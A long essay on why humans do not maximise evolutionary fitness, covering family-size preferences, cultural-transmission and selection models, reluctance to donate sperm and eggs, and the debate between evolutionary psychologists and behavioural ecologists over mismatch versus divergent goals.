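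The wish for children could have evolved as a separate drive, or people might learn it from the families around them. A separate drive need not have evolved, because sexual desire would have led to births and attachment to the baby would have led parents to care for it. But people who actively wanted a baby might have looked for a suitable partner sooner or waited for a better time to conceive, and so might have left more surviving children.

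The psychologists Gary and Sandra Brase tested whether longing for a baby ("baby fever") is a distinct desire. In 2012 they reported on 337 undergraduates and 853 people recruited online. Women said they felt the desire more often than men, and this difference did not simply follow the sex difference in sexual desire. The longing therefore seems to be more than a side effect of sexual desire. The result is weaker evidence that the longing evolved, since girls and boys also hear different things about parenthood.

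People's efforts to have children also show that an individual's wish for children can be distinct from sexual desire. Some couples undergo years of fertility treatment, which does not improve their sex lives, and others adopt. People who have plenty of sex but no children can be very unhappy about being childless. This holds even if much of the behaviour is learned.

An evolved desire for children could be satisfied after one or two, much as thirst is satisfied after enough water. In the ancestral environment, sexual desire would usually have led to a third and fourth child whether or not the parents wanted more, so selection for an insatiable desire for children would have been weaker. Eight in ten of the young adults in the UNFPA survey gave the joy and happiness that children bring as an important reason for having them. Two children may provide most of that joy, in which case the desire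 would be satisfied while most of the preference gap remained.

### Copying, conformity and the influence of relatives

An evolved desire for a baby cannot explain why people in rich countries want fewer children than their great-grandparents had, because genes have changed little since then. Colleran reviews models in which having a small family spreads from person to person, as an idea does. The models assume that people copy those who seem successful and tend to do what most others around them do. These habits probably raised fitness in the past, because working everything out for oneself is slow and risky.

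People who copy the successful also pick up habits that had nothing to do with that success, or that involved sacrifices made to achieve it. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd proposed that competition for prestigious positions in modernising societies led people to forgo children for the sake of their careers. Those who won the positions were then unusually visible. For example, a teacher who stopped at one child might have 600 pupils over her career. If one pupil in a hundred adopted her view of family life (an invented figure), she would pass it on to six people, as many as a mother of six would if all her children adopted hers.

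In a model by Yasuo Ihara and Marcus Feldman, a preference for small families can spread even if parents pass on only a liking for education. As average education rises, young people learn more from teachers and less from their parents, and the preference spreads along with schooling. Jeremy Kendal and his co-workers found that in their model such a preference could spread even against strong natural selection for high fertility, as long as people learned a lot from their peers and conformed only weakly to the old norm.

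Conformity slows this process at first and then speeds it up. While nearly everyone has six children, few people follow a couple who stop at two. Once small families are common, conforming couples have small families too. In another of the models, small-family norms also spread to neighbouring groups with less education than those groups would otherwise have needed to adopt them. This pattern fits the historical record, in which fertility often fell first among educated people and later among poorer neighbours who shared their language or religion.

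Lesley Newson and her co-workers emphasise the role of relatives, supposing that people encourage their kin to have children slightly more than they encourage anyone else, which makes sense in terms of inclusive fitness. In a village where most conversations are with kin, this slight bias can sustain a norm of large families. People who move to a city for school or work talk mostly to non-relatives, and the encouragement fades. Saraswati Devi's mother-in-law insisted that she go on having children after she wanted to stop, and a generation later Anita told UNFPA much the same about Saraswati. But Colleran cautions that the effects of kin on fertility vary greatly between societies.

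Most of the models assume that high-status people already have fewer children, so they can explain how small families spread but not why high-status people began to limit theirs. Copying is also difficult to distinguish from independent reactions to the same conditions. If two neighbours both stop at two children after a secondary school opens nearby, one may have imitated the other, or both may have responded to the school fees. Colleran describes the evidence from studies of social networks as equivocal.

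If the cultural accounts are right, the human tendency to copy successful people is itself mismatched. For most of human history, people with wealth and status tended to have more surviving children, so copying them was a reasonable way to increase fitness. In many modern societies, the people with the most prestige have small families, so this mismatched way of learning can give people a divergent goal. A woman who has come to want two children in this way really does want two, and learning where the wish came from gives her no reason to have a third.

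### Whether selection will restore larger families

People who want and have many children contribute more to the next generation than people who want none. If their children share this desire, it should become more common and fertility should eventually recover. Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued in 2019 that inherited differences in fertility make the world's population unlikely to stabilise in the foreseeable future.

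The speed of a genetic recovery depends on heritability, the share of the variation between people in a population that goes with genetic differences between them. The standard formula is

R = h² × S.

R is the change in the average from one generation to the next, and h² is the heritability. S is the average among parents, counting each couple once for every child they have, minus the average among all couples.

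Suppose that of ten couples, two have no children, three have one, three have two, one has three and one has four. They have 16 children, or 1.6 per couple. The average child comes from a larger family, because large families contain more children. Three of the 16 come from families of one, six from families of two, three from a family of three and four from a family of four, which gives an average of 2.5. S, the difference between the two averages, is 0.9. With an invented heritability of 0.2, R, the change per generation, is 0.18, and fertility would rise from 1.6 to above 2.1 in three generations.

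Twin studies find some heritability for number of children in rich countries, but the estimates vary with place and period. In the Icelandic records from before the fall in fertility, parents' and children's family sizes were uncorrelated. Contraception may have changed this. When births depended mainly on health and breastfeeding, a gene that made a woman want more children had little effect on how many she had, but now it could have a large effect.

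The calculation also assumes that nothing else changes for about ninety years. According to McPhillips and colleagues, the birth rate in the United States is nearly 20% lower than it was two decades ago. By the same rough conversion as before, it fell by about 0.4 children per woman in less than one generation, which is more than twice the predicted genetic gain.

Children can also inherit a way of life from their parents without any genetic difference, and recovery then depends on how many of them keep it. In a hypothetical population, 5% of people belong to a group whose couples have three children, and all other couples have 1.4. People marry within their group and all children survive. The table shows the large-family group's share of the population if all its children stay, and if 40% of them leave in each generation to live like everyone else.

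| Generation | All children stay | 40% leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 6% |
| 2 | 19% | 7% |
| 3 | 34% | 9% |
| 4 | 53% | 10% |

If all the group's children stay in it, the group is a majority after four generations, and average fertility has risen from about 1.5 to 2.2. If 40% leave, the group's share eventually levels off at a quarter and average fertility at 1.8, so the population keeps shrinking. The group can maintain its numbers only if fewer than a third of its children leave. Old Order Anabaptists in the United States, such as the Amish, have kept their fertility high within a low-fertility society, which Colleran attributes to their cultural isolation.

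Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist built two models of this contest. As Colleran describes them, both distinguish an inherited preference from the lifestyle people adopt, and 80% of the population starts with a latent preference for few children. In one model, children closely resemble their parents in their preferences, and large families inevitably take over. In the other, children resemble their parents less and several preferences affect fertility, so new small-family lifestyles can keep appearing. Low fertility can then persist because each time selection makes people resistant to one reason for having few children, another appears.

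Birth rates have not yet recovered. In 2016 Colleran discussed a recent rise in fertility in the most developed countries and considered whether selection might already be favouring people who value reproduction over status. Record lows since then in the European Union and the United States suggest that the rise was temporary. Selection for wanting children could still be under way but too slow to notice.

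Aitken expects changes in selection to reduce fecundity, the biological capacity to have children. When large families were normal, couples who conceived easily left more children. If nearly everyone stops at two, conceiving easily brings little advantage, and genes that reduce fecundity can accumulate. Fertility treatment might speed this up by enabling people with such genes to reproduce. The hypothesis is speculative, and later childbearing could counteract the decline by favouring women who can still conceive at 38. But if selection for wanting children occurs alongside weaker selection for being able to conceive, later generations might want more children than people do now and have more trouble having them.

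## Reluctance to donate sperm and eggs

A couple who want only two children could pass on more of their genes by donating sperm or eggs. Many parents stop at two so that they can provide well for each child, but that reason doesn't apply to donation, because other people would pay for the resulting children and raise them. Reluctance to donate therefore looks like the strongest evidence that people do not seek fitness.

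The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that if people literally tried to replicate their genes, men would queue outside sperm banks and women would pay to have their eggs collected and given away (reprinted in *Top 20 Steven Pinker Quotes*, Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly observe that people compete far more for promotions and places at elite universities than for chances to donate, and that sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors (*A lot of people want kids*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

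### What a sperm donor gains in fitness

A child inherits half of its father's genes, so a man who raises two genetic children passes on the equivalent of one full copy of his genome (2 × ½ = 1). A sperm donor whose donations lead to ten births passes on the equivalent of five copies (10 × ½ = 5), in addition to any he passes on through children at home. To pass on as much by helping his full siblings, he would have to enable them to raise twenty extra children.

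British rules make ten births per sperm donor possible. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates UK fertility clinics, limits each donor to ten families and reminds clinics that they must enforce this limit (HFEA, 2024). The average is probably lower. Based on figures in HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026), donor sperm led to about 3,500 births in 2024, and about 800 new sperm donors registered. That suggests 4.4 births per donor, or 2.2 genome-equivalents, which is still more than twice what a man gets from raising two children of his own. Donors whose sperm is imported may also have children in other countries.

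Pacey, Pennings and colleagues (2023), in *An analysis of the outcome of 11 712 men*, followed men who applied to the sperm bank Cryos International in Denmark and the United States. Cryos accepted 3.79% of them and released their samples for use. However, University of Sheffield's *Less than four in 100 men accepted to be sperm donors* reports that 55% of the applicants withdrew. If those men would otherwise have been accepted at the same rate as the rest, an applicant who persisted had about an 8% chance of acceptance. At 4.4 births per donor, he could expect about 0.18 genome-equivalents from applying, more than a third of what a child at home would add. For someone who wanted fitness, this would be well worth the effort of a questionnaire and some medical tests.

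### A shortage of donors

The small number of sperm donors is not good evidence by itself, because clinics do not need many. If every man in Britain wanted to maximise his fitness, only a few could donate, since one donor can supply ten families. But the others would compete for the places, and clinics could charge them to donate. Instead, demand for donated sperm and eggs exceeds supply in most countries, as Whyte, Chan and colleagues (2022) report in *Understanding the Reasons Why Men and Women Do Not Donate Gametes*.

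The UK has more than ten million men aged 18 to 45, but only 300 to 400 men become sperm donors each year. At that rate, at most about one man in a thousand donates at any point between those ages. Donors of imported sperm made up 57% of newly registered sperm donors in 2024, up from 33% in 2014. Over roughly the same decade, the number of patients seeking treatment with donor sperm or eggs rose from about 5,200 to 9,200 a year, according to the HFEA's 2026 evidence to a parliamentary committee.

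Paying donors is a criminal offence in the UK, but clinics may compensate them for their costs, up to £45 per visit for sperm donors and £985 per cycle for egg donors. The limits did not change between 2011 and 2024, so inflation made them worth less, yet the number of British donors stayed about the same. The HFEA infers that compensation is not the main reason people donate. Clinics may also be bad at recruiting. A commentator in BioNews' *HFEA reports increase in sperm donor conceived children* argues that clinics waste the goodwill of men who would donate if donating were simpler.

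### Reasons for refusing

In the most informative experiment, Emond and Scheib (1998, *Why not donate sperm*) asked some men whether they would donate sperm for research and others whether they would donate it for insemination. Of the men asked about research, 67% said yes, compared with 24% of those asked about insemination. Embarrassment and inconvenience cannot easily explain the difference, because a man has to produce a sample in either case. The prospect of children made the men less willing, whereas a man who wanted fitness would have had a strong reason to donate for insemination and none to donate for research.

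Emond and Scheib also offered the men possible reasons for and against donating. Money and helping a couple in need were the most popular reasons in favour, and the chance to produce children was the least popular. The most popular reason against was that donating might produce children the man would never meet. *Motivational stimuli to donate sperm among non-donor students* found a similar order for the reasons in favour. On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated money 3.8 on average as an incentive, helping others 3.4 and passing on their genes 2.3. They rated loss of anonymity 4.0 as a deterrent and future regret 3.8.

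These studies asked people to rate reasons the researchers supplied. Whyte and colleagues instead let 1,027 Australians who had never donated explain why in their own words. More than a third had never considered donating, and one 33-year-old man said that nobody had asked him. About 70% of the women and 62% of the men were willing to donate under some condition, such as more information, payment or control over who received the donation. Only 11% of the women and 15% of the men refused outright. The researchers recruited participants through Facebook, so these percentages may not hold for Australians in general, and people who say they are willing may never donate.

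Some respondents objected to strangers raising "their" children but would have donated to a relative or close friend. A donor's genetic child carries half of the donor's genes whoever raises it, so Whyte and colleagues' label for these answers, "kin selection and inclusive fitness", is misleading. A sister who raises the child spends time and money that she might have spent on other relatives, whereas a stranger uses none of the family's resources. One 26-year-old woman said she would feel that she ought to be the parent too. Parental attachment kept children alive in the ancestral environment, but here it gives her a reason not to donate.

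### Anonymity, legal risk and social cost

Donors who registered in the UK after 1 April 2005 cannot remain anonymous. At 18, a person conceived from their donation can ask for the donor's name and last known address. Surveys suggested that ending anonymity would deter donors. *Feasibility of an altruistic sperm donation program in Canada* cites a Danish survey in which 67% of donors said they would stop if they could no longer be anonymous.

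The number of sperm and egg donors registering each year in Britain rose from fewer than 1,000 in the early 1990s to more than 2,300 by 2019, according to HFEA's *Rise of egg and sperm donation ends heartache for thousands*, so there was no lasting collapse. Imports contributed to the increase, so the total does not show how many British men the new law put off. At Cryos, where applicants could choose whether to be identifiable, four in ten initially agreed to it.

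Other worries concern money and relationships. One man in the Australian survey feared having to pay child support, although a man who donates through a licensed British clinic does not become the child's legal father. The students thought donating might harm a future relationship or family. These are sensible reasons for people who value their privacy, savings and marriages, but they would rarely deter someone who valued only fitness. For example, if donating reduced a man's chance of having two children at home from 90% to 60% (both figures are invented), he would lose 0.3 genome-equivalents on average and gain about 2.2 from donating.

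### What donors want

People who do donate mostly say they want to help. In *A comparison of the characteristics, motivations, preferences and expectations of men*, 63% of sperm-bank donors and 87% of men who donated through the internet rated this motive as very important. Many former donors in *Experiences and attitudes of Danish men who were sperm donors* had also been students who wanted easy money. One recalled dropping in, collecting his payment and not giving it another thought, though he may have raised his fitness more than most fathers do.

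But some donors do care about passing on their genes. In *Online sperm donation*, a survey of men on a website that connects donors with recipients, the median rating for passing on their genes was 4 out of 5, lower than for helping others but much higher than for payment. Passing on genes was also a theme in *Coping with rejection as a sperm donor*, which reports interviews with 19 Danish applicants whom a sperm bank had turned down. The ratings do not show whether such men want to leave something of themselves behind, which one or two children could achieve, or want as many genetic children as possible.

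A very few men behave as if they want as many children as possible. The HFEA's evidence cites a 2025 BBC report of a judge's warning about a private donor who said he had fathered 180 children. If so, he passed on 90 genome-equivalents, as many as 90 men with two children each. In 2023 a court in The Hague barred another man, who had fathered at least 550 children, from donating to new parents. Such men can exceed clinics' limits by arranging donations themselves or using several clinics.

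These cases show that a man without a ruler's wealth or power can now have hundreds of genetic children and that hardly anyone tries, but they do not show that prolific donors want fitness itself. In an essay in Discover, Pinker gives the rule that nobody strives to spread their genes, and treats a fertility doctor who secretly used his own semen and donors to a sperm bank for Nobel laureates as rare exceptions. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some of the people who seem to be exceptions enjoy beating the competition and would compete just as hard over children without DNA.

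### Egg donation

Refusing to donate eggs is weaker evidence than refusing to donate sperm, because donating eggs is much harder. A donor takes drugs that make her ovaries produce more eggs than usual, and a doctor then collects them. About a third of women who have this treatment develop a mild form of ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome, a reaction to the drugs. Severe cases are rare. British clinics reported 67 severe or critical cases in 2024/25, among more than 100,000 cycles of fertility treatment of all kinds. Infection, bleeding and bowel injury are also possible but rare.

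An egg donation also produces fewer children than a sperm donor can have. *An analysis of the outcome of 2,443 women applying to be donors* (Pacey, Lassen and colleagues, 2026) covers applicants to Cryos in Florida, where each donation usually went to one recipient and occasionally to two. If a donation led to one birth, the donor would pass on half her genome, as she would with a child of her own, but without the pregnancy or the upbringing. Cryos paid $5,000 to $5,500 per donation and allowed each donor up to six.

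Only 61 of the 2,443 applicants had eggs frozen for use. Just over half did not meet the initial requirements, such as being between 18 and 30, and about a fifth had a health problem or failed a test. Another 26% withdrew or stopped responding, which is more than half of those who met the initial requirements. Many therefore lost interest before the hardest part, although what they learned about it may have put some of them off.

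Someone who wanted fitness might also refuse to donate out of fear for their own fertility. A third of the women in the Australian survey gave answers about their reproductive history or plans, compared with 12% of the men. Some women wanted to keep their eggs for their own use, and others thought that donating might make it harder to have children later. A 21-year-old woman who hopes for three children could reasonably refuse if she believed this, because having none would mean passing on one and a half fewer genome-equivalents.

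Nevertheless, more women than men become donors in Britain. There were 1,570 new egg donors in 2024, most of them from the UK, while 300 to 400 British men donate sperm in a typical year. Clinics need more egg donors because each one supplies fewer families, and most of their sperm donors, but few of their egg donors, come from abroad. The difference does not show that women are more eager to pass on their genes. *Psychosocial aspects of identity-release gamete donation*, a review, reports that sperm donors mention spreading their genes more often than egg donors do.

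### Whether reluctance to donate is a mismatch

Nothing in the ancestral environment resembled a sperm bank. Men could have genetic children only through sex, so selection could favour sexual desire without favouring any desire to donate sperm. Donor clinics offer neither a sexual partner nor a baby to hold, and they have existed for too few generations for selection to have produced a drive to donate. This would explain why so many people have never considered donating.

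Yet reluctance to donate is not a mismatch in the strict sense, because people who ignore clinics have as many children as they would if clinics did not exist. Male jewel beetles lose chances to mate because they respond to bottles, but people who don't donate lose only an opportunity that their ancestors never had. The novelty of clinics can explain why no drive makes people want to donate, but not why they don't work out the benefit and donate anyway, as they would if fitness were their goal.

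Divergent goals explain men's reluctance to donate sperm better than environmental mismatch does. Men know that donated sperm produces children, and many are less willing to donate for that reason. Sex, partners and the children they raise already satisfy their drives, and donating would provide none of these. Many still do not want to donate, although it would raise their low fitness and is cheap, legal and available in most large cities.

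IVF patients are evidence that people do care about genetic relatedness, because they go to great trouble to have children who are genetically theirs. About 53,000 people had IVF in the UK in 2024. The National Health Service funded only 28% of cycles, so most patients paid for their own. In 81% of IVF births, both the egg and the sperm came from the patient and her partner. Many people clearly prefer a related child, although using their own eggs and sperm is also the simplest option when it works. But they want to raise that child themselves, and one or two are usually enough. According to HFEA's *Trends in egg and sperm donation*, clinics with egg-sharing schemes offer IVF patients cheaper treatment if they donate some of their eggs, and 348 women registered as donors this way in 2016. A patient who cared only about passing on her genes would donate her spare eggs without a discount.

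## How the cases compare and whether the two explanations exclude each other

People who overeat, use contraception, have small families or ignore sperm banks all appear to lose fitness. They differ in whether they get what they want and in what they do once they understand the effect on their fitness. The confidence ratings below are judgements about the evidence, not measurements.

| Case | Did the drive raise fitness ancestrally? | Do people still get what it seeks? | Do informed people take a remedy, and why? | Verdict | Confidence |
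|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overeating | Yes (appetite) | Mostly | Many try, for health, looks and comfort | Appetite does not suit the food supply; loss of fitness unproven | High for the overeating, low for the loss of fitness |
| Contraception to space births | Yes (sexual desire) | Yes | They stop when they want another child | Little or no fitness failure | Moderate |
| Contraception to avoid having children | Yes (sexual desire) | Yes | Rarely; those who do want a child to raise | Mismatch and divergent goal | High |
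| Stopping at two to provide for them | Yes (wish to provide) | Yes | Rarely | Mismatch and divergent goal | High that fitness falls, moderate on why people want so few |
| Fewer children than wanted | Probably (wish for a child) | No | Yes, such as fertility treatment, for a child to raise | A defeated goal, though the goal was not fitness; partly mismatch | Moderate |
| Not donating sperm | No drive to donate existed | Yes, through sex and children at home | Few donate, mostly to help others or for money | Divergent goal without mismatch | High |
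| Not donating eggs | No drive to donate existed | Yes, through sex and children at home | Few donate, mostly to help others | Divergent goal without mismatch | Moderate, because donating is medically demanding |

### Why one case can have both explanations

Both explanations apply to two of these cases, so they do not exclude each other. The formula for mismatch compares a trait's expected fitness in the present and ancestral environments, and has no term for what the organism wants. Bourrat and Griffiths mention the "goals" of the mechanisms that regulate the body, but only in the sense that a thermostat has a goal. Suppose a man has no children because of a vasectomy, but his desire for sex would once have given him five. His case fits the formula whether he is delighted with the operation or regrets it.

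The following invented figures for two kinds of men show how a man's environment and goal together affect the number of children he would have.

| What the man wants | Without contraceptives | With contraceptives |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and company | 5 | 0 |
| As many descendants as possible | 5 | 5 |

The man who wants sex and company has five fewer children once contraceptives arrive. The number would not have fallen if contraceptives had never arrived, or if he had wanted descendants. The drop can't be split into a part due to contraceptives and a part due to his goal, just as a field's area can't be split into a part due to its length and a part due to its width.

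Which explanation is more useful depends on the comparison. Contraceptives explain why a childless man has fewer children than an ancestor with the same desires. They do not explain why his neighbour, who can buy the same contraceptives, has four, because that difference comes from what the two men want.

Without contraceptives, both men have five children, so the figures also show that a goal can diverge from fitness long before it reduces fitness.

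Mismatch and divergent goals exclude each other if "mismatch" includes the claim that people were aiming at fitness and missed. On that stronger reading, a man who learned that his vasectomy had lowered his fitness would want to reverse it for that reason, but hardly anyone does. The stronger reading therefore fails for contraception and small families, although the mismatch formula still applies to both.

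Either explanation can also hold without the other. Men who ignore sperm banks have a divergent goal, but the arrival of sperm banks did not lower their fitness. In the opposite case, a woman's long training leaves her too old to have all the children she wants, so her new environment has lowered her fitness by keeping her from reaching her own goal.

Sometimes a mismatch gives a person a divergent goal. Bourrat and Griffiths describe how infants use the flavours in milk to learn which tastes to like. Formula lacks the taste of vegetables, so a child who learns from it may avoid them later. She really does dislike vegetables, and may be good at getting meals without them, but she acquired the dislike through a way of learning that suited breast milk. People who copy the small families of prestigious neighbours may acquire a divergent goal in the same way.

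### What hunger aims at

It is tempting to say that overeating is different because hunger is well aimed and modern food defeats it, whereas people who use contraception never aimed at reproduction. But hunger never aimed at fitness either, and whether it is well aimed depends on how one describes its aim:

| What hunger is supposed to seek | After a sugary drink | After an artificially sweetened drink |
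|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | Obtained | Obtained |
| Calories | Obtained | Not obtained |
| Nourishment | Mostly not obtained | Not obtained |
| Descendants | Little or no effect | Little or no effect |

The same person with the same sugary drink can be described in two ways, depending on what we take the goal of hunger to be. If the goal is sweetness, she has achieved it, and her ill health is a side effect. If the goal is nourishment, she has mistaken the drink for something nourishing.

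Philosophers often discuss this problem using a frog that snaps at any small, dark, moving object. In a pond such objects are nearly always flies, but the frog will also snap at an air-gun pellet. As with the beetle and the bottle, either the frog has mistaken the pellet for food, or it was after small, dark, moving things and has caught one. The evolutionary history seems to fit both descriptions, because the ancestral frogs that caught such things were the same ones that caught food.

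The example comes from a debate about teleological theories, which explain what a mental state is about by the biological function of the mechanisms that produce and use it. According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to these theories is that biological functions are too indeterminate to fix what a state is about. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* finds weaknesses in two earlier solutions and defends another, so some philosophers still think the problem can be solved, but they have not agreed on how.

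Evolutionary psychologists face the same problem when they say what a human drive is for. *The role of 'the environment' in cognitive and evolutionary psychology* calls it the disjunction problem and adds a "grain problem" of how finely to divide the tasks that ancestors faced. Choosing food might be one task or many, such as finding protein and avoiding poison. Proposed solutions seem to require detailed knowledge of the ancestral environment, which is often unavailable.

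Bourrat and Griffiths choose the broadest description, arguing that it is ultimately inadequate to regard the body's regulatory mechanisms as targeting anything other than maximum fitness. They reason that no single diet maximizes an animal's lifespan, number of offspring and immune strength, so selection should have set its appetite at a compromise that reflects how much each of these mattered in the ancestral environment.

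This explains why the target is where it is, but it doesn't show that appetite pursues fitness. Suppose a landlord sets a thermostat to 19 degrees to save money. If gas became free, the thermostat would still hold the room at 19 degrees, because it responds only to temperature.

Researchers can narrow down the goal of a drive in the same way, by changing one candidate while holding the others constant. After two weeks on a low-protein diet, volunteers chose savoury, high-protein food without eating more calories in total, so part of human appetite responds to something more specific than energy. No comparable evidence suggests that the goal of appetite is to have descendants. A woman still gets hungry after her tubes are tied, although eating then does very little for her fitness. By this test, hunger is no better aimed at fitness than sexual desire is. It seems better aimed only because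 people describe hunger by a result they approve of, nourishment, and sexual desire by the pleasure it brings.

### Cofnas's account of mismatch

The philosopher Nathan Cofnas defines mismatch by what a trait is for, rather than by its effect on fitness. A trait's selected effects are those that caused selection to favour it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is a selected effect, because only pumping helped animals survive. Cofnas counts as a mismatch any environmental change that prevents a trait from producing its selected effects or makes it worse at producing them.

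He distinguishes four ways this can happen. A trait may fail to develop properly, as when children who learn to read become short-sighted. It may develop normally but no longer work, like the pale colouring of peppered moths after soot killed the pale lichen on English trees. An animal may misread its surroundings, as when a jackdaw reared by people later courts humans. Or it may read them correctly but respond in a way that no longer achieves anything, in the wrong order, or at the wrong rate.

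Cofnas illustrates the last possibility with a cat in a flat. A wild cat stalks, pounces, kills and eats, and each step normally leads to the next. The cat in the flat stalks shadows, pounces on string and eats from a dish. Contraception breaks up human reproduction in much the same way. Attraction used to lead to sex, sex to pregnancy, and pregnancy to a baby whom the parents cared for. A couple with a contraceptive implant have the attraction and the sex without the pregnancy or the baby. On Cofnas's account this is a mismatch even if the couple haven't mistaken one thing for another, since selection surely favoured sexual desire partly because it led to conception.

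Overeating is harder to classify. Appetite still produces its selected effect in a supermarket if selection favoured it for getting people enough food, but often does not if selection favoured it for getting them the right amount. A definition based on selected effects has the same problem here as in the frog case, because someone still has to decide how to describe the effect.

Bourrat and Griffiths object to Cofnas's definition of mismatch for a different reason. An animal's rule for balancing protein against fat and carbohydrate is useful only when the animal cannot get the right proportions. If it finds a single new food that contains everything it needs, neither this rule nor its other adaptations for balancing its diet operate. Cofnas would have to call this animal severely mismatched, even though its diet is as good as it has ever been. Bourrat and Griffiths cannot see what use medical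 researchers would have for such a definition. Cofnas replies, in effect, that his definition has the advantage of leaving open whether a new environment is good or bad for the animals in it. A definition that includes harm to fitness is more useful for explaining why people leave few descendants.

We could know the function of every human trait and still not know what a person wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that teleological theories treat the "norms" of function as descriptive, not prescriptive. If the function of sexual desire is to produce children, a man's desire does not perform its function after his vasectomy, but that does not mean he has failed at anything he was trying to do or that he ought to have had children.

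### How much the choice of remedies shows

Many people who overeat ask their doctors for drugs that reduce hunger, while most people who use contraception would resist anyone who tried to take it away. Neither group makes its choice for the sake of fitness, so the difference cannot be that one group wants fitness and the other does not, even though it looks like a sharp division between environmental mismatch and divergent goals.

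Using contraception is much better evidence about people's goals than trying to lose weight is, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 60 in 100 overweight people who care only about health and comfort would take an appetite drug, and 50 in 100 who care only about reproductive fitness would too, because losing weight might help them find a partner or conceive. The first group is only 1.2 times as likely to take the drug, so taking it is almost no evidence of which goal a person has. Now suppose 90 in 100 couples with ordinary aims use contraception to stop at two children, but only 5 in 100 couples who want fitness do. The couples with ordinary aims are 18 times as likely to use it.

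The remedies also work differently. An appetite drug weakens the drive, whereas a contraceptive leaves the drive alone and removes one of its results. The counterpart of the contraceptive pill would be a pill that let people eat as much as they liked without becoming fat or ill. Many people who now take appetite drugs would probably switch to it. They would then look just like people who use contraception, satisfying a drive without the unwanted result, although their aims would be the same as before.

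The remedies people choose show whether they are failing by their own standards. Many dieters are, while most couples who use contraception are not. But this difference would exist even if neither appetite nor contraception affected fitness.

### The dispute over whether people track fitness

The argument so far assumes that people do not adjust their behaviour to keep their fitness high. Anthropologists and biologists argued fiercely in the 1980s and 1990s about whether they do. Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour affects reproduction under particular conditions, thought that people adjust, often without knowing it. Evolutionary psychologists, including Symons, Tooby and Cosmides, thought that people rely on specific inherited mechanisms, which may or may not suit present conditions.

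The anthropologist William Irons proposed in 1979 that people strive for whatever their culture values, such as livestock in a herding society, and that those who succeed generally have more children. Irons's colleague Paul Turke gave consciousness a similar role. According to Symons, Turke argued that people evolved the ability to imagine how social situations might turn out in order to cope with the new conditions that human cultures keep creating. If so, new conditions should not reduce human fitness much, although Turke allowed that behaviour might go "off track" in some new environments.

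The biologist Austin Hughes went further and, in a passage that Tooby and Cosmides quote, called explanations of present behaviour by past advantages very weak. He thought a biological explanation of a widespread habit should refer to what the habit contributes to inclusive fitness now.

Behavioural ecologists did not generally believe that people consciously want fitness. Alexander (1990) suggests that people may pursue status because it goes with power, power with wealth, and wealth with the means to reproduce, yet vehemently deny that reproduction is their goal. Symons reports a further argument that people maximise fitness better if they do not know they are doing it. The two schools therefore mostly agreed about conscious motives but disagreed about whether something beneath those motives keeps behaviour directed at fitness when conditions change.

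Alexander's chain shows how much this matters. If status correlates with power at 0.8, power with wealth at 0.8 and wealth with the means to reproduce at 0.8, and each affects only the next, then status correlates with the means to reproduce at 0.8³, or about 0.51, so seeking status serves a man's reproduction fairly well. If wealth then stops bringing any reproductive benefit, that correlation falls to zero, however much status he gains. A mechanism that tracked fitness would switch to a different goal. The Quebec men Pérusse studied, whose status did not correlate with their number of children, do not seem to have switched.

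Much of the dispute concerned what researchers can learn from counting children. Napoleon Chagnon had found that Yanomamö men in the Amazon who had killed someone had more children than other men of the same age. Turke took this as evidence that men are adapted to seek a reputation for fierceness where it is advantageous. Symons answered that Chagnon had counted killings, not reputations, and that many psychological mechanisms could produce the same correlation. He made a similar point about a study of Tibetan families in which brothers share a wife. The study concluded that such marriages raise fitness under certain conditions, but those conditions included landlords, monasteries and taxes, which are too recent for people to have evolved a response.

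Symons's simplest example is a person stepping out of the way of a truck. People who do this probably have more children than people who don't, but comparing how many children each group has is not how anyone would study human vision. Tooby and Cosmides add that a match between behaviour and fitness also needs explaining. Geographers noticed that the coasts of Africa and the Americas fit together, but the fit made sense only when plate tectonics supplied a cause. Behaviour matches fitness in living things because past selection shaped mechanisms that happen still to work.

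A separate argument against widespread mismatch comes from niche construction, the process by which organisms change the environments that select them. Termites keep their mounds at a steady temperature, so their larvae seldom experience the weather outside. Laland (2006) argues that such effects count against the idea that modern humans are unusually badly adapted to their environment. People heat their houses and treat their water, so many old drives probably work as well as ever. But people change their surroundings to suit what they want, which protects fitness when what they want also promotes it, as clean water does. Contraceptives are niche construction too, and they suit people's wishes very well while leaving them with fewer descendants. Bourrat and Griffiths note that Laland and his co-author Gillian Brown themselves regard the existence of some mismatch as a truism.

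The modern cases support the evolutionary psychologists' view. A mechanism that tracked fitness through new conditions should have led people to compete for places as sperm donors, and should have led rich parents to have more children once nearly all of them survived. People adjust their family size within a few years when house prices or school fees affect something they care about, which counts against the objection that the mechanism needs more time to adjust. An evolutionary psychologist could also accept Turke's own explanation of small families. He suggested that people have no strong wish to conceive apart from their wish for sex, but a very strong wish to raise children well once they are born. When relatives no longer live nearby to help, parents have to put more into raising each child, so they have fewer.

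However, Symons was too dismissive of counting descendants. He called the claim that human behaviour is surprisingly adaptive a tautology, because it means only that people must have whatever machinery makes them behave as adaptively as they do. But if the claim is that the machinery roughly maximises fitness in general, it can be tested, and the Swedish registers are evidence against it. Without such counts, nobody could have ruled out that small families leave more descendants in the long run.

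### Soares's offer

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2022) tries to show more directly that people do not have fitness as their goal. He first imagines someone offering to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a reasoning module that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food. If losing the enjoyment would make you less attractive to partners, the person would adjust your attractiveness to compensate. Someone who wanted only fitness would accept at once, but Soares would not.

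His stronger offer is to kill you and use your atoms to build something that promotes your genes' inclusive fitness as well as those atoms can. Most people would find this horrifying, though it would be close to the best offer imaginable for someone who wanted only fitness.

People may refuse simply because they do not want to die. Soares anticipates this objection by saying that he would gladly let something replace him if it pursued his own values, or more exactly what he would want on ideal reflection. But he would also expect it to bring him back before long. The two replacements he describes therefore differ in whether he survives as well as in what they pursue, so comparing them does not isolate his attitude to fitness.

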